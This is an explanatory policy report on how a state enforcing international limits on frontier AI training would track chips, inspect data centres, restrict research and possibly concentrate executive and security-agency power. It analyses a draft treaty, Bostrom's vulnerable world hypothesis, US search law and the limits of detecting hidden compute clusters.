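# Power concentration inside a state that polices global AI development

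## What policing AI development would involve

Proposals to limit the most capable AI systems worldwide all need an enforcer, meaning the state that enforces the limits or the leading state in a coalition that does. The enforcer has to find the specialised chips on which companies train AI, monitor how the owners use them, and stop people who break the rules, at home and in other countries. Most of this work would fall to its executive (the head of government and the departments and agencies that answer to that person) and its security agencies (the intelligence services, the armed forces and the national police). The concern is that the work would shift power towards them and weaken the checks and balances on them, meaning the ability of legislatures, courts, regional governments, the press and individual officials to refuse, expose or reverse what the executive does.

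Power could concentrate slowly through what political scientists call executive aggrandisement, in which an elected executive gradually weakens the checks on its power, often by lawful steps. It could also concentrate abruptly through an AI-enabled coup, in which one person or a small group seizes power illegitimately by relying on advanced AI instead of broad human support. Both risks reflect an older problem, the guardianship dilemma, which is that a force strong enough to protect a state may be strong enough to take it over. Supporters of limits on AI development reply that an AI race without limits would concentrate power even more. How serious the danger is depends a good deal on what the policing consists of, which in turn depends on how companies build AI.

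### Why chips are the point of control

A company trains an AI model by running an enormous number of calculations that adjust the model's internal settings until its answers improve. Each calculation is called a floating-point operation (FLOP), and the usual measure of a training run's size is its total number of FLOP. Compute is the computing power used to perform these calculations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) attributes recent advances in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, primarily to growth in compute.

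Chips are easier to police than algorithms because they are physical, expensive and hard to make. Better algorithms matter too, but anyone can copy them. Nvidia, an American company, designs the vast majority of AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, has around 90 per cent of the market for making the most advanced logic chips, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines needed to make them. Training a frontier model takes thousands of AI chips, and large collections of them are hard to hide because of the buildings and power they need. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find, and that intelligence services can probably locate one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 chips, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

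This makes it practical to set a training threshold, an amount of training compute above which a run needs approval or is illegal. The threshold is only a proxy for what a model can do. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but they want to prevent dangerous models from being trained, and nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it.

An H100 is an Nvidia chip that was in common use in 2025, and an H100-equivalent is any quantity of chips with the same computing power. One H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision, and about twice that at the coarser 8-bit precision. Sixteen of them, running at 8-bit precision and half their theoretical speed, perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, so they take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. If the law forbids runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and nobody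 can own more than sixteen unmonitored H100s, a secret violation would therefore take about two years.

A fixed number of FLOP can train a more capable model each year because algorithms improve. On the historical estimate that Scher and colleagues use, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three annually. After three years at this rate, someone could use 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model that needed 2.7 × 10²⁵ when the threshold was set. A single invention can cause a faster drop. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7.2. An enforcer therefore has to keep lowering its thresholds and watching ever smaller collections of chips, or else suppress research on algorithms. These demands are the main support for the claim that a lasting ban needs a police state.

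### A draft treaty

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. They wrote their proposal as a treaty with fifteen articles to show who would do what, and they describe its numbers as best guesses. The aim is to prevent superintelligence, AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to build it safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades.

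The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and it may use only techniques on an approved list. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission. Existing models may receive at most 10²³ FLOP of further training. Some companies had already exceeded the 10²⁴ limit. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, and Scher and colleagues estimated that between 50 and 100 models were above the limit in mid-2025.

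Within 120 days, each state must locate every cluster of AI chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and bring it into a declared facility under continuous monitoring. Private owners may keep their chips and continue running existing models. States must also ban research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on better AI chips. Each state must assign a domestic agency to stay in contact with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish violations. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, remains legal.

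An Executive Council governs all this by consensus, starting with two members, the United States and China. A technical body under it sets the detailed rules, and in urgent cases the head of that body can immediately change the thresholds or the boundaries of forbidden research for thirty days. Amendments to the treaty itself take effect once the Council agrees. The article on revision gives national legislatures no part in this, although a country's own constitution might.

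Verification means checking that parties obey the limits. It differs from enforcement in that a state can take part without having any power to coerce anyone. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that verification could widen the scope for cooperation between the two countries by giving each more confidence in the other. In the draft, though, the same national agencies do much of both the verification and the enforcement. Intelligence services and police find the chips, and the United States and China each run their own verification effort. Scher and colleagues considered giving the international body its own espionage capacity but rejected the idea as unprecedented and unnecessary.

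The response to an open violation starts with diplomacy, trade and asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those fail, or if there is no time for them, a state may take what the draft calls Protective Actions: sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips, or military strikes on AI hardware. Scher and colleagues require that the evidence be credible, that the action be necessary and proportionate, and that the acting state publish its reasons and not use the threat as a pretext for annexation or regime change. But a single state can act on its own judgement, and the Council reviews the action afterwards. Since the Council needs consensus, the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself. The definitions also presume that any unauthorised development beyond the limits is an attempt to create superintelligence.

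Scher and colleagues accept that authoritarians could misuse centralised AI infrastructure, monitored training and lists of researchers. They suggest narrow legal authority, transparency and multilateral control as safeguards, and they think the current AI race poses a greater risk of authoritarianism. They may understate how much policing a later ban would need, because they wrote for the models of 2025 and concentrated on training. They say that if developers have already built models that can do catastrophic harm or automate AI research, governments must also control the use of those models, by more invasive means.

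### Whether the enforcer is bound

Writers who agree on the need for limits disagree about the enforcer's own AI work. There are three basic regimes:

- In a binding regime, the limits apply to the enforcer as they do to everyone else.
- In an exempt-enforcer regime, the enforcer may build AI beyond the limits that it imposes on others.
- In a shared-project regime, only a project that several states run together may go beyond the limits.

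The draft treaty sets up a binding regime whose executive would gain information and coercive powers, but not AI that the rest of society lacks. That limit has gaps. The technical body can authorise particular activities above the training ban's threshold, such as safety evaluations and medical technology, unless the United States or China objects. Military and intelligence data centres can also be inspected less intrusively than commercial ones, to protect their owners' secrets. Scher and colleagues defend this concession as necessary to get states to sign. An executive that wanted a hidden advantage would presumably start with these data centres.

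A regime that exempts its enforcer is close to one of the rival plans that Scher and colleagues list, in which a country races ahead while slowing its opponents. The enforcer would stay stronger than any country that cheated. But the officials who police everyone else's AI would also control the only frontier systems, leaving courts, legislators and private companies at home with nothing comparable. Countries may also be unable to agree on such a regime. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should use the threat of throttling to secure a mutual one. If he is right, a regime that exempted only the United States would have to rest on pressure instead of consent, and applying that pressure would be another task for US security agencies.

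Supporters of a shared project hope to keep developing AI without a race between states. Much then depends on where the machines are located and whether one government could take them over. A treaty that begins by binding everybody could also end with a shared project, since Scher and colleagues name a globally monitored development project as one possible condition for lifting their restrictions.

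### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Much of this debate goes back to *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what it would take to survive a sufficiently dangerous invention. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed in their effects. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can uninvent it. Bostrom's example is a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Physics, rather than good policy, is the reason real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

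Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from breaking the law. There is no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. And people's motives vary so widely that a few would cause destruction even if they suffered greatly for it.

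Bostrom thought that changing people's motives or steering research would give only partial protection, which left two general remedies. The first is preventive policing that can intercept almost anyone preparing an act of mass destruction. In its extreme form, which Bostrom named the High-tech Panopticon, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software classifies what the wearer is doing, and officers intervene when it looks suspicious. The second is global governance strong enough to hold states to agreements. For the purposes of the hypothesis, Bostrom wrote, this would not require a world parliament, because a superpower dominant enough to impose a scheme on everyone else in an emergency would suffice. Such a superpower would be an enforcer as this report uses the term.

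How strongly the argument supports policing AI depends on how many people could build the dangerous system. Bostrom mentioned a race to superintelligence as a case in which the danger comes from the incentives of a few powerful actors. He is doubtful about domestic surveillance for dangers of this type, because it might help states verify treaties but could just as well worsen conflict between them. Mass surveillance becomes relevant when ordinary individuals can cause the disaster. AI that needs thousands of chips poses the first type of danger, but falling compute requirements move it toward the second, which it would reach if somebody could train it on consumer computers.

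Bostrom also warned that better social control could protect despots from rebellion. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, the regime might never allow anyone to try an alternative. A surveillance system takes years to build and a black ball may give only days of notice, so the authorities might have to build the system in advance and leave it on standby. Bostrom called this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepted that building such a system carries a risk even if nobody intends to use it. Requiring several independent parties to consent before the system runs would reduce the risk, and a system designed carefully in a calm period might prevent a government from hastily building a worse one in a crisis. Bostrom did not judge whether these benefits outweigh the risk, and said little about which offices inside the dominant state would control the system.

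### The politics of late 2026

When Scher and colleagues published their draft, they said the political will for it did not exist. The mood has since changed, though mainly in what people are willing to ask for. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories included Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI. Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they wanted the option to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown.

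By September, Amodei (2026) was calling for an immediate slowdown in AI improvement in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that AI had been advancing drastically fast since about the summer. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits to capability and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the idea.

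Governments have moved more cautiously. In September President Trump and President Xi agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In the same month six American companies signed a White House accord consisting of voluntary commitments, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks' *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026). On 23 November, Al Jazeera reported, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework with independent oversight. A week later the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, said in a statement from his office that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a compact on human control of AI.

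There is still no global regime that tracks chips, caps training and stops violators, and the bills before the US Congress that would create a national regulator have not become law. In July 2026, China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* reported the signing of an agreement on a global AI organization. In *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, Fauchet (2026) calls for a worldwide agreement because voluntary limits reward whoever ignores them, but leaves open whether companies, governments or an independent body should monitor compliance.

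## What the state learns by monitoring chips and data centres

To enforce a limit on training, a government has to know who owns AI chips, where the chips are and what the owners do with them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates declarations of ownership from declarations of use. An ownership declaration covers how many chips a company has and where they are. Baker and colleagues consider this much less sensitive than use, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. An enforcer would learn little about anybody's work from ownership declarations alone, but it also needs declarations of use, because the same chips can run a lawful chatbot or train an unlawful model. Those declarations cover the model's weights (the learned settings that make up the model), its training data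 and its code, which are most of what an AI company has to protect.

The table shows what data each monitoring step would collect. Writers on verification mostly don't specify which agency would hold the data, so the third column gives the most likely holder. The last column lists uses the data would make possible, whether or not anyone intends them.

| Step | Data collected | Likely holder | What the data reveal | Other possible uses |
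|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding existing chips | Owners' reports, sales records, electricity use, satellite images, tips | A technology regulator, the police and intelligence services | Which firms, universities and individuals own AI chips, and who supplied them | Tax and customs cases; choosing targets for seizure or sabotage |
| Registering new chips | Serial numbers, buyers, locations, planned transfers | The regulator and an international body | Each company's capacity and expansion plans | Favouring or squeezing particular firms; industrial espionage |
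| Identifying cloud customers | Names, owners, stated purpose, hours of chip use | Cloud companies, which report to the regulator | Who is preparing a large project | Watching critics, rivals or foreign nationals |
| Telling training from other work | Power and network readings; sometimes code, data and models | Inspectors and the international body | Anything from the type of work to trade secrets and personal records | Copying models; reading users' data |
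| Inspecting sites | Chip counts, camera footage, interviews, documents | Inspectors and the officials who accompany them | Layout, security and staff | Evidence for unrelated prosecutions |

### Finding the chips that already exist

To find chips, the draft treaty first requires anyone who owns more than sixteen H100-equivalents to report them to the government, which compares the reports with several years of sales records from chip makers such as Nvidia and Huawei and server companies such as Dell. Scher and colleagues think these records would also help expose secret state projects, because even a classified programme has probably bought chips through traceable channels at some point.

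The state can use electricity consumption to check for the largest sites without relying on anyone's honesty. One H100 draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them needs the power supply of a small city. Generating the power on site would not hide the data centre well. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, estimates that running 10,000 chips on diesel would take about one tanker of fuel a day. But high consumption is only grounds for suspicion, because aluminium smelters also use a lot of power. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit every smelter to make sure that nobody has turned one into a data centre.

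Small clusters are hard to find with records and satellite images. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, too little to stand out in electricity records. For a government searching its own territory, Scher and colleagues rate satellite images as very useful down to about 10,000 chips and sales records down to about 1,000. At sixteen chips, the only methods they still rate as very useful are owners' own reports, payments to people who hand over their chips, monitoring of the black market, and sting operations in which officers pose as buyers or sellers. A state that wants to find clusters this small would therefore need police work as well as records.

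Finding hidden chips would take a lot of police work. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The treaty sets a 120-day deadline, but the timetable in their appendix allows two years for finding clusters of 16 to 100 chips. During that time, investigators would collect information about repair shops, small resellers and their customers, most of whom would have nothing to do with frontier AI.

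### Registering new chips

Governments can track new chips more easily because few factories make them. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would follow each chip from fabrication through testing and sale to its installation in a declared site. A register would list the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips in every declared cluster, and how those chips are connected. Governments would update it every 90 days and give 14 days' notice of any transfer, which the treaty's technical body would have to approve. The register and the notices would therefore show what a company already owned and where it was about to expand.

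Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, see compute as the most practical point at which to regulate AI, but they warn that governments should work out how "corrupt or oppressive policymakers" could misuse a registry before building one. They also worry that information could leak from a regulator. If it combined reports from several leading developers, it would have an unusually good picture of frontier AI, which spies would want. An employee who left the regulator for one of the developers could also take valuable knowledge along. Such leaks could speed up the AI race, which the reports were supposed to slow.

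*AI Model Registries* (2024) acknowledges similar risks but cites precedents for storing such information securely, including the US government's records on nuclear plants and high-risk chemical plants. However, in January 2024 hackers broke into the online system that held the chemical plant records. The federal cybersecurity agency that ran the system found no evidence that the hackers had taken data, but warned companies that they might have had access to site security plans.

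The draft treaty would also require its technical body to give the United States and China all the data it receives, unfiltered, to support verification efforts that build on their intelligence services. This makes sense between two governments that don't trust each other, but information an American company submits to comply with a rule about chips would then reach both Chinese and American intelligence. American law would have to determine what American agencies could do with it.

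### Identifying cloud customers

Many developers rent chips from cloud companies instead of buying them. For billing, the cloud companies already record how many hours each customer uses, on which chips, and how those chips are networked. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, judges that governments could use these records for monitoring now, without new equipment. "Know your customer" rules, which come from banking, would add to these records the customer's identity, ultimate owners and key staff, and the purpose of the work. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to write such rules for foreign customers of American cloud companies. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

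Ansari describes a proposal in which each cloud company counts a customer's hours and raises a warning as the total approaches a reporting threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. This protects privacy but would miss a customer who stays under the threshold by dividing the work among several companies. To catch that customer, someone has to combine the records of all the cloud companies, and the combined records would be much more useful for political or commercial spying than any one company's.

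Whether these checks affect ordinary people depends on the threshold. Sastry and colleagues argue that they need not. The 2023 order applied to customers who rented enough compute for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which would have cost at least $100 million, far more than a start-up or university lab could spend. But at the price of $5.60 per chip-hour that Sastry and colleagues used, the smallest run that needs approval under the draft treaty would cost about $16,000, which plenty of start-ups and university departments could afford.

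### Telling training from other work

Since the draft lets companies keep running existing models, inspectors have to distinguish training from inference, which means using a finished model to answer questions or do tasks. The least intrusive way is to measure the chips from outside. Ansari reports that software can use signs such as power use and network traffic to identify AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. But those results come from settings where nobody was trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who disguise their work. There are also no published false-alarm rates for detection from power use. If a system wrongly flagged 5 per cent of 10,000 lawful jobs, investigators would have 500 false alarms to look into, and they might have to read customers' code to clear them.

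Restricting the connections between chips could avoid some of this. Chips exchange much more data in large training runs than in inference. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips with very limited connections to the outside. The groups could still answer users' questions but couldn't efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to anyone's code. But this wouldn't be enough to enforce a limit as low as the draft's, because 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP by themselves in about three months.

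In a stronger check, the owner declares every job and inspectors rerun random parts of each to see whether they get the same result. This requires access to the models, code and data. Baker and colleagues hope to do the checking on secured computers that release little more than whether the job passed, but much of the technology still needs research. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. A government that started monitoring soon would therefore have to be more intrusive than one that waited for better tools.

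Developers would have to disclose even more to get a new training run approved. The draft requires them to submit all their training code and let the technical body's staff examine all their training data. Scher and colleagues recognise that these data may contain health records, bank details and trade secrets, so they call for supervised access, a log of who looked at what, and a ban on inspectors taking data away. Even with those precautions, inspectors could see the records of people who have never owned an AI chip and don't know that their records are in a training set.

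Another proposal is to build the monitoring into the chips. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that chips that examine their own computations for malicious use would be at least "a government-mandated security vulnerability", and at worst a backdoor through which the government could watch all AI computing on those chips. This objection is weaker for a chip that only counts operations, since a total reveals little about the work. Monitoring could also use external devices that record traffic between chips. Baker and colleagues are concerned that a government could secretly design these devices for spying or sabotage, and recommend that both sides examine the designs and scan the finished devices.

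### The law on entering private sites

The draft calls for continuous verification at every declared site, possibly with inspectors and tamper-proof cameras. The United States already keeps officials permanently in some private businesses. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, and slaughterhouses may not operate without a government inspector on site.

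Other businesses have more protection. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, and in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) the Supreme Court held that workplace-safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses them entry. Inspectors can get one without evidence of a violation if they chose the business under a neutral inspection plan. *New York v. Burger* (1987) allows inspections without a warrant in closely regulated industries if the law sets clear limits on them. But the Court said in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) that it had recognised only four such industries (liquor, firearms, mining and car junkyards), and it refused to add hotels. Data centres have no comparable history of regulation, so Congress could not safely assume that inspectors may enter without a warrant.

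The closest model is the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which international inspectors visit private chemical plants. Scher and colleagues based their challenge inspections, which are visits to sites suspected of a violation, on those in the convention. They also cite the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 as a precedent for applying a treaty to American companies. Under that act, the government first asks the owner for consent. If the owner refuses a routine inspection of a declared plant, the government must get an administrative warrant. It tells a judge why the plant is subject to inspection and what the inspectors will examine, but does not have to show that anyone has broken the law. If the owner refuses a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause and a specific description of what it is looking for. A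 foreign government's suspicion is not enough to establish probable cause. The convention lets countries take their constitutional limits on searches into account when they grant access.

If Congress copied these rules for AI, judges would do little to limit inspections of declared data centres, because every declared site would qualify for inspection. Judges would matter more when the government wanted to enter a warehouse suspected of hiding chips. The evidence might come from an informant or an intercepted message that an intelligence service was reluctant to show to a judge. Judges would also have less time, because the draft treaty requires access within 24 hours of the Executive Council's decision, whereas the convention allows up to 108 hours between the inspectors' arrival in the country and their access to the site. In the meantime, officials could search people and vehicles leaving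 the site, which the convention doesn't allow for people or their private cars.

The 1998 act also lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. A similar clause in an AI law would let the executive keep inspectors out of its own data centres, while private owners would have to rely on the courts. The stricter warrant rule has had no real test, because no country requested a challenge inspection during the convention's first 25 years.

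Cloud customers have weaker protection than building owners. Under *Patel*, a hotel must have a chance to challenge a demand for its guest records before it faces a penalty. A cloud company could probably claim the same right, but the right would belong to the company, which holds the records, and not to its customers. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Court held that people have no Fourth Amendment claim over records their bank keeps about them. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) made an exception for long-term phone location records, but it is uncertain whether courts would extend it to records of rented computing.

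### How large the intrusion would be

The main argument that monitoring would be a small intrusion is that AI chips are rare. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. Few people have one at home, because they are expensive and designed for data centres. Governments already track far more ordinary things, including cash payments of more than $10,000 to American businesses. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues on these grounds that states could find and monitor the relevant sites with minimal effect on consumer hardware.

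This argument is good when applied to the ownership of chips, because a regulator could know where most of the world's AI chips are without learning anything about most people. It is much less convincing when applied to their use, because one data centre can serve millions of customers. Sastry and colleagues warn that governments could use control over compute to restrict civil liberties and entrench authoritarian rule, and they recommend leaving small-scale computing alone. Baker and colleagues likewise limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of chips for months. The draft treaty starts at sixteen chips, so these assurances do not apply to it. The threshold may also have to fall as algorithms improve, and If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies concedes that plans for stopping AI later would restrict personal freedom more.

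### What requires secret intelligence

Much of the monitoring could work through open declarations. Companies can register their chips, cloud companies can identify their customers, and inspectors can visit declared sites under published rules. Satellite images can confirm where the largest data centres are. The public could see the rules and the total number of chips even if each company's entry stayed confidential.

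Declarations cannot rule out hidden clusters. Tracking chips from the factory would help with new ones, but not with those already bought or smuggled. Baker and colleagues propose three methods that rely on the people involved: protecting whistleblowers, interviewing staff, and using national intelligence services. They consider these the easiest to use at short notice, because the more technical methods are not ready. An early regime would therefore depend heavily on informants and spies, whose reports are hard for outsiders to check. Baker and colleagues say better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but advise against developing them because they could be abused.

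At home, police with warrants could do most of the searching without intelligence services. Those services are harder to replace abroad, where the enforcer cannot compel anyone to report. The hardest case is a secret project run by the enforcer's own executive, because the executive's agencies would have little reason to look for it and could easily conceal it. Exposing it would probably take a whistleblower or a foreign intelligence service. The draft prohibits retaliation against whistleblowers and offers them asylum in other countries, but the United States or China could use its Executive Council veto to block a challenge inspection of its own site.

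## Whether monitoring would spread to ordinary computers and researchers

The draft treaty starts monitoring at sixteen H100-equivalents, more than almost any individual owns. The faster researchers find ways to train the same model with less compute, the faster the enforcer would have to lower its limits, which might eventually reach machines that ordinary people own.

### How fast the threshold would have to fall

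Suppose that a certain capability takes C₀ FLOP to train today, and that better algorithms divide the requirement by g each year. After t years the requirement is:

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

If C₀ is 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft's ceiling, and g is 3, the rate that Scher and colleagues use, the requirement falls below 10²² FLOP after about 4.2 years. The draft requires no permission for runs that small, so anyone could then lawfully train, without telling anybody, a model as capable as one trained at the ceiling when the treaty began. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that the requirement falls about sixfold a year, which shortens the wait to about 2.6 years. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (Barnett, 2023) cites an older estimate for computer vision, with a warning about its wide uncertainty, that the requirement halves every nine months. At that rate, the wait would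 be about five years.

The table applies the formula to sixteen H100s, the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored, each running at 40 per cent of 10¹⁵ operations per second.

| Years since the start | FLOP needed (g = 3) | Time on sixteen H100s | FLOP needed (g = 6) | Time on sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 5 years | 10²⁴ | 5 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 20 months | 1.7 × 10²³ | 10 months |
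| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 201 days | 2.8 × 10²² | 50 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 67 days | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 8 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 22 days | 7.7 × 10²⁰ | 33 hours |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 7 days | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 6 hours |

Scher and colleagues assume a faster speed, at which the cluster needs two years instead of five at the start, and 27 days instead of 67 after three years of threefold annual progress.

A single H100 at the table's speed performs about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in a year. With threefold annual progress, the requirement would fall to that level after four years, and a home computer with a tenth of the speed could meet it about two years later. This somewhat overstates the home computer's ability, because it has much less memory than data-centre chips and would probably train more slowly than its operation count suggests. But home computers also get faster. Barnett points out that the price of computation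 has halved every two to three years since 1945, so even if an international ban raised the price of hardware by 1,000 per cent, continued progress might cancel the increase within a decade.

The weak point in this arithmetic is C₀, because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would take. Scher and colleagues set their ceiling below the level at which they expected 2025 algorithms to become dangerous, partly to leave room for progress. The proposals *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would forbid only training above 10²⁷ FLOP. If the first dangerous system would need 10²⁷ FLOP today, the requirement would fall to 10²⁴ in 6.3 years at threefold progress a year and in 3.9 years at sixfold. Each tenfold increase in C₀ would delay the problem by only 2.1 years at the slower rate and 1.3 years at the faster one.

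Once prohibited AI models can be trained on computers too small for the enforcer to monitor, the enforcer has to monitor smaller computers, slow the research that reduces the computing power needed for training, or let the limit lapse. Scher and colleagues choose to restrict research. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to do so even if it worked.

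### How small a cluster the enforcer could find

A state may have little ability to monitor smaller machines anyway. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) call the compute threshold at which a policy stops working the "enforcement breaking point." They divide enforcement into controlling the chips that inspectors already monitor, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden ones. As the threshold falls, they expect finding hidden chips to fail first. They expect the other two tasks to remain feasible, since inspectors can cut the power to a monitored site and only a few factories make the chips.

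Small data centres are hard to recognise from outside. One with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers or chiller plants, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an experimental satellite-image classifier that identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size.

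Enforcing the draft treaty would require policing small clusters from the start, even before algorithms improve much. At the speed in the table, 10,000 H100s reach the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days, 1,000 in a month and 100 in under ten months. A cluster of 100, which could fit in a shipping container, could therefore break the ceiling within the treaty's first year. Better algorithms would add to the policing, because after three years of threefold annual progress the same cluster could train an equally capable model in eleven days.

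Sales records can help put a rough limit on the number of hidden chips. The research group Epoch AI has counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and can trace 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the others, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. They caution that their 10,000-chip detection threshold rests on one analysis of public data, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But they cannot rule out secret clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if the owner is actively hiding the site.

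Their analysis leaves out consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors, but the draft treaty partly covers them. Its limit on unmonitored clusters applies to any sufficiently powerful collection of chips that someone could repurpose for AI, and its drafters suggest that the limit might have to drop to eight H100-equivalents. They also consider requiring registration of every sale of such chips, but reject it for now because they expect few loose chips to remain.

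A sales register would be a moderate next step. The state would record who bought a powerful card, much as it records who owns a car, but not what they did with it. The step after that, detecting whether people had combined many home computers over the internet, would be much more intrusive because the state would need to inspect either the machines or the traffic between them. The draft's ban on research into ways to train models across scattered computers is meant to avoid this problem.

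### Restricting research and watching researchers

The draft treaty would restrict research into general-purpose AI and better chips, and its technical body would classify each topic as prohibited or controlled. National governments would monitor controlled research and open it to international review. They would have to prevent anyone in their territory from doing prohibited research, and could not fund, host, teach or publish it themselves. Scher and colleagues would extend the restrictions beyond machine learning, for instance to brain-inspired AI, if another approach seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. They also mention restricting work on consumer hardware that can train AI efficiently.

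They believe relatively few people, probably thousands or tens of thousands, have the skills to contribute to this research. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. David Luan, the head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large compute budget to build a frontier model. Wider definitions give much larger numbers. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, about a million work for the most relevant hardware companies, and several million or even tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

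Besides intelligence work, monitoring could include interviewing people who have worked on restricted topics or now work in neighbouring fields, checking where they are employed, and placing auditors inside high-risk organisations. American and Chinese officials would conduct the interviews, and the researcher's own government could supervise them to prevent misconduct. But a researcher who knew of a secret government project would then have to reveal it in front of officials from that government. Scher and colleagues say penalties may need to be severe, and suggest in a footnote that states could explore treating deliberate attempts to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

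For a few hundred specialists, this would resemble the restrictions that people with security clearances already accept. Governments could make it less coercive by paying them to do other work, as the International Science and Technology Center, established in 1994, did for former Soviet nuclear scientists. Monitoring of neighbouring fields is the part of the scheme most likely to grow, because somebody has to decide which fields are close enough to AI to include. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a different approach to machine intelligence might need only a few researchers and common hardware. The relevant researchers could then be mathematicians or neuroscientists who would not appear on any list of AI company employees.

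Monitoring could also reach people who only use AI, because a sufficiently capable model could help them discover better training methods. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough for this to matter. Models have improved greatly since, so there would be more reason for a treaty signed now to require monitoring of users' requests. AI companies already monitor some requests to catch people trying to make biological weapons, but a search for forbidden AI research would cover ordinary programming and mathematics, which are much more common.

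### Research as speech

Someone who discovers a cheaper way to train AI models can describe it in a paper or a few hundred lines of code. Barnett argues that small experiments and openly shared ideas sustain most algorithmic progress, and that stopping that progress would probably take a global police force that suppresses "what is ordinarily considered free speech".

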